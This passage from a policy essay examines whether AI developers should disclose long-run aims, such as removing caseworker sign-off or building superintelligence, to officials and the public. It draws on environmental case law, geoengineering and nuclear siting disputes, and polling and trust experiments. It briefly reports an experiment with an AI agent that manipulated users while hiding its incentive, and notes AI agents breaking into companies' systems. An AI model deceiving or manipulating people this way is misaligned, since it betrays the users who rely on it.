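The court also limited how far ahead a report must look. A report did not have to predict the unforeseeable or discuss an idea that was only "a gleam in a planner's eye". The court contrasted the university with an oil company drilling two exploratory wells, where nobody could know whether commercial production would follow. But uncertainty did not excuse saying nothing about later stages. In another case the court cited, an oil company had always meant to build a pipeline if its well proved productive, and the court in that case thought the report could have discussed the pipeline in at least general terms.

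The underlying difficulty was timing. A report written too early is guesswork, and one written too late meets what the court called "bureaucratic and financial momentum". Staged communication has the same difficulty. The two-part test suggests that the applicant should describe later steps as precisely as it currently can, and give the details when it has them.

The chancellor had described the Regents' plan in a public newsletter, but the report was still inadequate. In faulting the university for a related omission, its failure to discuss other sites, the court quoted an earlier ruling that what officials may have known from other writings "cannot supply what is lacking in the report". By the same rule, a chief executive's published essays would not make up for what an AI company left out of its application.

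The court ordered a new report but let the laboratories that had already moved in keep operating, so the neighbours won less than they wanted. The Planning Report (1992) records that the university then produced six volumes, which opponents also challenged. The university won that challenge in 1993.

### A release whose maker expects successors

California's statute concerns the physical environment, so nobody could use it to sue a developer for failing to mention the loss of human control. An official can still use its test when she writes an application form.

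The rule works well for the plan to end the caseworker's sign-off. If the developer's internal schedule puts this change in the second year, it is foreseeable even if the board has not yet voted on it. It would also turn software that sorts claims into software that decides them. The developer should therefore describe the plan at the start.

More capable successors are a less obvious case. Nearly every developer expects to build them, and OpenAI has published a target date for an automated AI researcher, so almost any release meets the first part of the test. If that were enough, every application would have to describe the future systems the developer expects to build. The second part must therefore decide most cases, and the answer depends largely on the contract.

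Suppose the department signs for five years and the developer brings out a new model every six months. If the contract lets the developer install each one without further approval, the department will use ten models after assessing one, and by approving today's agents it in effect approves the other nine. The developer should then state in its application what the successors may be allowed to do, who will check them and how many caseworkers it expects the department to need. If the contract instead names one version and requires a new approval for each replacement, most of that information can wait until the developer seeks those approvals. The California court allowed for this, holding that an agency which leaves a future action out of the first report must assess that action before approving it.

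But if the first version leads the office to stop hiring, that effect belongs in the first assessment, even though the damage will show only when a later version arrives.

A founder's hope that AI will one day govern fails the first part of the test unless there is a programme behind it. That result is sensible for a claims contract, but the test is harder to apply to a private company. The neighbours in San Francisco proved their case from a public university's letters, minutes and newsletters. A private company's equivalents are usually confidential, so an official would have to demand them to tell a vague hope from a scheduled plan.

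### Effects that somebody else brings about

The university itself was going to fill the building, but many of the long-run effects people fear from AI would be caused by other companies, other states or later governments. Courts have been much less consistent about effects that depend on the actions of others.

On 29 May 2025, the US Supreme Court took a narrow view of which later effects an environmental review must cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that authorises new railways, had approved it after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and several environmental groups complained that the review said too little about the drilling the railway would encourage at one end and the refining at the other. A federal appeals court agreed with them.

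The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that the lower court had not shown the agency enough deference, and that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require the board to consider upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies may also leave out the effects of projects they do not control. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority, called the ruling a "course correction of sorts", as the law firm Fredrikson notes. The outcome was hardly surprising, since *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* reports that the court has decided eighteen cases under the statute and environmental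 plaintiffs have lost them all.

Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result with a simpler argument. In their view, the board had no power to refuse a railway because of what people would do with the oil it carried, so studying the effects of that use could not have changed its decision.

Like the research ethics rule on long-range effects, that reasoning would excuse a benefits office from considering what other states might do with its pilot, but not what the same developer plans to do next in the same office, because the official has full power to refuse those plans. The ruling mainly limits what courts can force an agency to study, so an official can still ask about later stages.

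A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court had taken a very different approach to oil in *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey over 20 years. Surrey County Council granted permission after assessing the greenhouse gases that would escape from the site but ignoring those from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the permission, and three of the five judges ruled for her.

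Other people would refine the oil and burn it, a long way from Surrey. The majority held that this made no difference, because everyone agreed that the burning was inevitable and that the council could estimate the emissions. Lord Leggatt contrasted oil with steel, which may end up in a car, an aircraft or a bridge. The operator of a steelworks might therefore reasonably say that it can't estimate the emissions from everything its customers will make.

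General-purpose AI is more like steel, because a company that sells a language model can't say what thousands of customers will do with it, and a forecast of the combined effect on government would be mostly conjecture. Agents built for one department, with a date for removing the human check, are closer to oil, because their next use is known and someone can count the decisions.

Lord Sales, in dissent, objected that a county council was the wrong body to judge emissions that national governments already deal with. His objection applies well to a county benefits office asked about superintelligence, but it assumes that a national body is looking at the question. Where none is, each local office can truthfully say that the matter is not its job, and the larger plan goes ahead without anyone having considered it.

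The majority did not give the council a veto over climate policy either. Surrey could still have approved the wells after assessing the emissions. The UK Supreme Court said the law aims to ensure that any consent is given "with full knowledge of the environmental cost". Lord Leggatt also gave a democratic reason, which Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch* quotes: "You can only care about what you know about".

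By analogy, the three rulings would treat later effects of the benefits agents roughly like this:

| Later effect | *Laurel Heights* | *Seven County* | *Finch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ends the sign-off in the second year, as scheduled | Assess at the start | Probably assess, as part of the same project | Assess, because it is close to certain |
| The developer installs more capable agents | Assess in general terms if the contract allows it | Officials decide how far to look | Assess whatever they can estimate |
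| Other states copy the pilot | Probably leave out | Leave out | Leave out, as with steel |
| A later government lets AI set budgets | Leave out unless there is a plan | Leave out | Leave out as conjecture |

The rulings disagree about oil but almost entirely agree about the first and last rows. Under any of them, there is a strong case for assessing a developer's own scheduled next step and very little case for assessing a distant political change that depends on other people.

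### Two small tests with a large purpose

Courts decide what officials must consider, but communities are free to weigh anything they think relevant. In two recent disputes over solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it, communities considered much more than the field test itself.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to release particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory in charge, planned to use less than 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, a toothpaste additive. If it tested sulphate, it would release less than an airliner does in a minute of flight.

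The disputed flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the Keutsch Group's balloon, propellers and communications without releasing any material. The group described it as a fairly standard flight, one of several hundred that scientists and companies make in the stratosphere each year. It had also asked an independent advisory committee to review the plan and promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

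Nobody had consulted the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the region. They learned of the flight from a network that campaigns against geoengineering, according to *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023). In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the organisers cancel it. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objected to the lack of consultation with the Sámi and with Swedish society, and to the "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology that SCoPEx was helping to develop, rather than to the balloon itself.

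The Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* reports that Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation decided at the end of March not to fly that year. The team never made the flight. It suspended work in August 2023, and its leader gave up the experiment in March 2024, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

The Saami Council counted the possible uses of the knowledge as a reason against the study, which American research ethics boards must not do. A serious objection is that if people may refuse a harmless test because they dislike where it might lead, nobody can find out whether the larger idea is dangerous. David Keith, who helped to lead SCoPEx, said that if controversial subjects needed large-scale consensus before anyone studied them, "we don't research topics". Backers of the two exploratory oil wells made the same point, arguing that they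 could not assess commercial production until they had drilled.

But the Sámi had a reason to object early. *Dimming the midnight sun* describes how Indigenous peoples often find that "consultation" means being told what others have already decided, and that a project becomes very hard to stop once enough money has been spent on it. They have learned to say no when in doubt, before it is too late. An official who expects to lose her caseworkers could object early for the same reason.

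Australian researchers tested a similar technology, cloud brightening, near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local traditional owners, one of whose representatives took part as an observer. So the long-run purpose alone does not prevent a trial from going ahead. The comparison is loose, because the Australian researchers could offer the traditional owners some hope of protecting the reef, while the Sámi had little to gain from a balloon test.

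The SCoPEx team had published its purpose and submitted to outside review, so it is unfair to treat the project as a warning against secrecy, as is sometimes done. But the team had not talked with the people under the flight path. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair of the committee thought that Harvard had set it up too late, several years into the project, which made it look like an afterthought. She also quoted one of the lead investigators on what he had learned from Sweden: "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". An AI developer that sees a candid rival lose a contract may draw the same conclusion.

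### Alameda

The second team was less open. On 2 April 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt mist from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to see whether their machine made droplets of the right size to brighten clouds. *A trial of cloud-brightening technology sparks controversy in a California city* gives the schedule as three sprays a day, four days a week, for 20 weeks, or 240 in all.

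The experiment ran for about 20 minutes. City officials, who had learned of it from the news, ordered a halt, saying it broke the museum's lease. The City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024), published that May, reported no indication that the spray had threatened health or the environment. The city's consultants later found no safety concerns either. In June the council voted unanimously to keep the experiment closed. The mayor said she wanted to understand the science, the technology and "where it's leading to".

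*Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) drew on more than 400 internal documents obtained through a public records request. A 2023 research plan described a further test, to go ahead only if the Alameda test succeeded. It would cover 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico, off the west coast of North America, Chile or south-central Africa. The plan put the combined cost of the two tests at $10 million to $20 million, and the team had sent it to a charity as part of a funding request.

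The documents also show how the team dealt with people nearby. In one text message, sent before a meeting with museum officials in August 2023, the sender advised getting help with an air quality review first but added, "I'd avoid scaring them overly". That November, a communications adviser told the team not to mention the Alameda study to a visiting radio reporter, but the broadcaster says the researchers did discuss it with the reporter.

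In SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), Sarah Doherty, who directs the programme, "categorically" denies that her team was working towards such an experiment. She says the plan contained theoretical descriptions based on published papers, and that the reporting confused them with unrelated meetings about observing the atmosphere. She accepts that the team waited too long to tell the public about its work.

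By the standard of *Laurel Heights*, the larger test was more definite than a planner's early idea but less definite than the university's future use of its empty floors. It had a size, a rough budget and a place in a funding request, but no chosen site, no ships and no permits. The closest precedent is the pipeline that an oil company would build only if its well produced oil. The team could have described the larger test and its uncertainty to the city in a paragraph. The team's earlier publication in scientific journals was no substitute, because a mayor is unlikely to read them.

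The council did not know about the ocean test, so it can't have been voting against it. Its members had other reasons to be annoyed, including the lease and how they had found out about the local trial. But they had little evidence of harm to Alameda, so such harm can't explain much of their decision. The mayor asked about the long run although no document had prompted her to, which suggests that people may treat a first step as part of something larger whether or not anyone has told them what that is.

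Withholding the information also failed to protect the research. By mid-June, Doherty was telling colleagues that the federal aircraft they had hoped to use would not be available soon.

After SCoPEx ended, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that any future project publish clear criteria and decision points for a launch and any later steps. These resemble the public schedule and fixed triggers that distinguish staging a project from concealing its later steps, and they would have given Alameda a plan to approve or refuse.

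### A right to leave

Nobody can present a nuclear waste repository as a small trial, because spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years and a town that agrees to bury it is deciding for people in the distant future. The agencies responsible have therefore had to disclose the final purpose at the start, while asking for permission in stages. Developers who promise to come back to the public later do not separate disclosure from permission in this way.

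The United States first tried compulsion. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site for a nuclear waste repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state's governor formally objected in 2002 and Congress overrode him, but Nevada kept fighting, and the Obama administration abandoned the project. In 2012 a federal commission recommended consent-based siting instead, in which communities volunteer, learn more as the studies advance, and can withdraw.

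Canada has taken such a process furthest in North America. In 2010 its Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to express interest, and 22 did. A community could begin by asking for information, without committing to anything. Desk studies came next, then fieldwork and drilling, and communities received money to hire their own advisers. Each community chose how to show whether its people were willing, and could withdraw at any time before signing a final agreement. In November 2024 the organisation selected a site in north-western Ontario, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue.

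This is close to the opposite of project splitting. Someone in Ignace who attended only the first meeting would have known that the last stage was a permanent repository. The later stages added detail about rock, transport and jobs, but no new purpose.

It must also be clear who holds a right to withdraw. In January 2013, two borough councils in Cumbria, north-west England, voted to continue looking for a repository site, while the county council above them voted to stop. The government had said it needed agreement at both levels, so the search there ended. The department, the legislature and the claimants might all want to hold the right in the case of the benefits agents. A contract that gives it only to the department leaves out the people whose money is at stake.

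The right can also expire without anybody cancelling it. Take the office of 400 caseworkers that loses 15% of them a year and does not replace them. If it would need 300 to take the work back, its staff falls below that number after about 21 months:

400 × 0.85<sup>*t*</sup> = 300, so *t* = ln 0.75 ÷ ln 0.85 ≈ 1.8 years

Even if the contract lets the department leave at any time in five years, leaving is easy for less than two of them. To keep it easy for all five, the contract would have to require the office to retain 300 trained people, and the state would have to pay for staff it may never need.

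In nuclear siting, too, a first step can turn out to be the last. Several countries have considered storing spent fuel above ground until a repository opens. If none opens, the temporary store becomes permanent by default. A town asked to host a temporary store therefore needs to know how the search for a repository is going, even though that search involves a different site and perhaps a different agency.

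### Data centres

AI companies ask towns directly for permission to build data centres, but the town often does not know which company is asking. A developer may approach officials under a code name and have them sign confidentiality agreements that conceal the eventual user. Companies have ordinary reasons for this secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they hear that a very rich buyer is interested, and competitors can learn from where a rival builds. Luban's version of the publicity principle accepts these reasons because they don't depend on avoiding a legitimate objection from residents.

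In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to avoid telling a newspaper how much water Google's data centres used. It gave up the following year, and the figures showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents have a stake in their water supply, and the fear that they might object is a poor reason to withhold the figures from them.

In Tucson, Arizona, officials discussed a development called Project Blue under confidentiality agreements. Local reporters found Amazon's cloud computing business named as the user in a 2023 county memo. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given the project city water. The refusal led the developer to adopt a design that needed less water and pursue the project outside the city limits, where the city had no power to end it.

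The final size of a site matters as much as the name of the user. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana as using more than two gigawatts of power, and in July he said it could grow to five gigawatts. The increase alone does not show project splitting, because a company may become more ambitious. But if the larger figure is already in a company's plans when it applies, the case closely resembles that of the half-empty building, and the utility needs the figure before it decides how many power stations to build.

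On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them. Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), which reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

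Those local costs probably explain most of the result. The zoning rule also fits this explanation. Keeping a data centre out protects a town's water and air but does very little to prevent superintelligence, because the company can build in the next county. Voters who mainly wanted to stop AI would have had better targets.

Some of these voters may still have been voting against AI. The Pew survey that Torres cites found plenty of unease about AI, and a ballot measure on data centres is one of the few chances uneasy people get to vote on anything connected with it. Campaigners also have an incentive to talk about water, because planning procedures allow for complaints about water but not about who will govern in 2050. Their stated reasons may therefore understate the wider unease. Vote totals can't show whether they do, but a survey could test it by asking the same voters whether they would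 accept the data centre if it raised nobody's bills, or whether they would have opposed a factory that used as much water.

Nobody had asked these voters about the companies' long-run aims either, so the results can't show what voters think of those aims. Under the rules for infrastructure, a town has a strong claim to know who will use a data centre, how large it will become and how much water and electricity it will use. The town has a weaker claim to an account of the companies' aims for superintelligence, because the tenant's computing, like the steel in *Finch*, has too many possible uses for a planning board to assess. A legislature deciding whether companies may build such systems at all has a much better claim to that account, and more power to act on it.

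## What candour does to trust and acceptance

A developer that leaves its long-run aims out of an application may expect people to refuse if they hear about them. Advocates of disclosure often answer that silence does more harm in the end, because the aims come out and people feel deceived. Polls and experiments support the developer's prediction better than the advocates'.

### What people say about the promised futures

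*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In these hopeful scenarios, AI does not kill everyone. Blue Rose Research polled a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults. The paper came out on 28 November 2026, less than four weeks after American voters voted against data centres in nearly all of their local ballots.

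| Answer, as Teslo reports it | Share |
|---|---|
| Would not give AI legal rights | 72% |
| Think people should make every major decision | 68% |
| Have a negative view of a future run by AI | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Would not want to live in a world that superintelligent AI runs | 59% |
| Would press a button to halt AI's progress | 58% |
| Want there to be no superintelligent AI agents | 45% |

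Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and the other 15% were unsure. Teslo points out that slightly more Americans, 23%, told Pew they wanted the United States to take over Greenland.

People object more to AI being in charge than to its existence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 22% of the sample (67 minus 45) viewed an AI-run future negatively but did not want to rule out superintelligent agents. This suggests that a developer would lose less support by saying it expects to build superintelligence than by saying it hopes for a handover. The reasons why 72% oppose legal rights for AI are less clear. Some may think software can't feel anything, while others may think it can but fear what it would do with rights. None of these seven figures concerns people merging with machines.

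Teslo reads the results as a rejection of AI "gone right". That fits the answers about work, but the other answers allow another explanation. Some respondents may not believe that a world run by superintelligent AI would go well, even when told to assume it. They might then be rejecting a future they think is dangerous rather than the pleasant one the pollster meant to ask about.

People's views of a world without work may also depend on who gets the money. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. They thought the gains should be shared broadly and equally. Some of the 65% who oppose a world without work may therefore be imagining themselves without an income. A developer that says only that it hopes to automate most jobs leaves out how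 the gains would be shared, which people would need to know to judge that hope.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, attacked one of Blue Rose's earlier surveys. Blue Rose's report gave prominence to the 69% of Americans who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and much less to a nearly even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The survey also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. These are good reasons to look at a poll's full results before its headlines. ITIF also dismissed the question about superintelligence as "a science-fiction hypothetical", but this criticism is less convincing when the heads of AI companies are publicly proposing limits on superintelligence.

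### How much the wording matters

Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data. He used only surveys of randomly sampled participants, because polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

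Even among good surveys, the results depended heavily on which answers people could choose from. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. So the share of Americans with a favourable view is about a tenth or about a third, depending on the question. But in all five surveys, more people were negative than positive.

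Polls on the pace of AI show the same pattern. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% said the use of AI was moving too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 55% said AI companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) |
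| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 77% said they should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until somebody can evaluate their systems' safety |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% said AI was advancing too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac results are 22 points apart, although the two polls were conducted only about a week apart. Quinnipiac attached a condition to stopping and slowing down, and people who would not halt AI outright may be willing to wait for a safety test. The two pollsters also recruited people differently, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

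Many people seem to prefer conditions on AI to a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A June survey of 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority preferred measures to make deployment safe over both an outright ban and leaving companies alone. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A developer that discloses an unpopular aim might therefore face demands for better terms more often than refusal.

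Some of the clearest poll results concern human control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm told respondents that superintelligent AI meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion.

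Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* is the closest match to the benefits office case. It reports that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. Ending the caseworker's sign-off would give AI much the same power over benefit claims.

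People also want a say. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and a target of AI industry spending. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires, so we learn little from this about whether voters want legislators, regulators or a referendum to decide. They also ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Many may not have thought hard about these questions, and their answers could change once they hear more.

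None of these polls described a particular supplier's aims and then asked whether to buy its software. A claimant could dread a government run by machines and still want AI agents to process her claim this week. The polls give a developer good reason to fear that candour would reduce its support, but they can't show by how much.

### Bad news about vaccines

Health authorities have faced a similar choice, since they also want people to agree and sometimes know things that might put them off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effects of openness in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people, half of them American and half Danish. Some participants read clear facts in favour of a hypothetical vaccine, and some read clear facts against it, such as that it was less effective than a flu vaccine.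 Others read vague reassurance, for example that it was "sufficiently effective".

Clear negative facts about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

How much candour reduces acceptance depends on what it is compared with. People are less willing to take a vaccine when told about its faults than when told about its strengths. But Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, note that the negative facts were barely more damaging to willingness than vague reassurance was. Developers who do not want to discuss ending the sign-off will often say something vague, such as that their agents support staff. If the vaccine results carry over, that will win them little more support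 than the truth would.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen described the hesitancy that openness causes as "reason-based". Authorities can respond to someone who can name her reason for hesitating. Similarly, an official who objects to losing the sign-off could agree to the contract if the developer offered to keep caseworkers for appeals. Someone who only suspects that the company is hiding something is much harder to answer.

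Balanced messages may also win sceptics' trust. In research summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found a message giving balanced evidence on Covid vaccines no less trustworthy than one written to persuade, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. The researchers got similar results with messages about nuclear power, which, like AI, needs a community's acceptance.

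These studies concern a product's faults, whereas a developer's hope of handing control to AI concerns its own goals. A patient who learns about a side effect still assumes that the health authority wants her to be well, but an official who learns that her supplier wants machines to run her department may conclude that its goals differ from hers. Experiments on vaccines don't measure how much trust she would then lose.

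Raising possibilities without evidence can do harm. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its statement on vaccines and autism to emphasise that nobody could rule out a link, although scientists agree that there is none. A University of Vienna team tested the new wording on nearly 3,000 Americans, and BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine, reports that the wording directly encouraged vaccine hesitancy and mistrust. A developer that fills its application with guesses about the next century might do similar harm. That risk favours limiting disclosure to adopted plans and evidence-based forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because the CDC's wording misrepresented the evidence, while a developer that reports its own hopes is telling the truth.

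### Uncertainty and later disappointment

Developers often say their plans are too uncertain to disclose. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a source less. Four were online, with 4,249 people in total, and the fifth ran on the live BBC News website with 1,531. In one experiment, everybody read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also read that the figure could be anywhere from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

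Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the four online experiments. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Effect on | Giving a range | Saying only that there is uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. In the BBC experiment, readers who saw that unemployment was between 3.7% and 4.1% trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only 3.9%. Attitudes to immigration made no difference to how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later found much the same in a survey experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

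A developer should therefore write that it expects to end the sign-off between 18 and 30 months after launch, rather than that arrangements may change. But these experiments mostly concerned facts about the present, which better data could settle. People generally dislike uncertainty about the future when they have to make a decision, as an official choosing a supplier does.

Two British studies tested whether early candour helps later. Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in December 2020 about a hypothetical Covid vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its safety or effectiveness, and others saw the same estimate with a range around it. The range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. Everyone then learned that the real figure was at the bad end of the range. On effectiveness, people who had seen the range were now significantly more willing to take the vaccine than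 those who had not. The safety result was similar but not quite significant, perhaps because a rise in serious side effects from 2 to 6 in 10,000 still seemed small.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 participants to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, with an explanation of why nobody could be more precise. At first, the groups trusted the representative equally. Then both learned that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell by 0.34 standard deviations more among those who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, by the same amount.

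This is the best evidence that false confidence does more harm later, but it is modest because the sample was small and the messages differed in several ways besides the range. In both studies the bad news also came within minutes, while a department might learn of its supplier's plan years after signing. Most importantly, the speakers had overstated what they knew, and neither study tested someone who said nothing about a plan and was then found out.

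### What happens with AI

An experiment with a manipulative AI agent comes closer to that case, and its results are less encouraging for advocates of candour. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), one group of participants received disclosures about the agent's manipulation and a control group did not. At the end, the researchers told everyone the agent's true incentive.

The disclosures reduced people's belief that the agent had good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations. Even after the control group had also learned the truth, the people who were told earlier rated the agent's advice lower than the control group did, by 0.34 to 0.51. A developer thinking only of its reputation might conclude that it should wait to disclose.

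That conclusion goes too far, because the disclosures came from a tool for exposing manipulation, and an agent that admitted its own incentive might have earned some credit for honesty. People in the control group had also already formed a view of the advice and may have been slow to revise it. Both groups trusted AI in general less after the study than before, so a company that hides its aims may damage its competitors as well as itself.

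Batteux and colleagues studied a confident claim that turned out to be wrong, and in the manipulation experiment a motive was revealed late. Together, the two studies suggest that promising caseworkers will always decide is riskier for a developer than not mentioning the subject. This may explain why a cautious company would prefer silence, though it does not make silence honest.

Other AI studies test which messages win attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal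 dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then moving to emerging problems and finally to future ones.

This supports staging only within a single conversation, which is what Engagious recommends. Its audiences heard about the distant future before they went home, so supporters of staged communication can't cite it as a reason to wait several years. They also can't argue that early talk of existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found that it does not.

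All of these messages were about danger. A message about a company's hopes might have very different effects, especially if listeners see those hopes as a threat.

### Whether warnings caused the hostility

Some commentators think candour has already hurt the AI industry. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders of AI companies repeatedly told people that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled when people believe it. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2015 Altman had told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. President Trump made a similar complaint in September 2026, when he blamed "negative forces" for raising the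 subject of guardrails.

Amodei had answered this kind of criticism in August, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduces. He agreed that the public views AI negatively but did not think warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. He said a cheerful marketing campaign would not help, because most people now think it deceptive to say AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thought it fair to criticise AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering on their big promises.

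The surveys give each side some support. When Pew first asked in November 2021, people more concerned than excited about AI already outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one. The extinction statement came 18 months later, so it can't explain that ratio. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Older distrust alone doesn't explain the increase, and warnings may have contributed to it. But people also saw AI agents break into other companies' systems, and many worried about their jobs or about data centres nearby. Pew also changed its question's wording slightly, though it treats the results as one trend.

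Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) fits Amodei's explanation better. In that survey, 57% of Americans said the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79% worried that the government has no plan for the loss of whole industries. Blue Rose concludes that AI is arriving in an economy people already consider rigged. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he thought about machines killing people, he mentioned the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

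Some statements may cause anger because people dislike the future they describe. Teslo quotes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects almost everyone to become permanently unemployable and depend on government welfare, and said people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". A better communications strategy might have kept the remark out of the news, but it would not have prevented the job losses Lin expects.

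Whether warnings or older distrust contributed more to the hostility matters less for disclosure than it may seem, because neither cause shows that an official can do without the information. If warnings caused the hostility, developers have a commercial reason to say less. If older distrust caused it, people will doubt a company's promises however it phrases them, and a signed statement with enforceable terms should do more good than another hopeful essay.

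### Support, trust and valid consent

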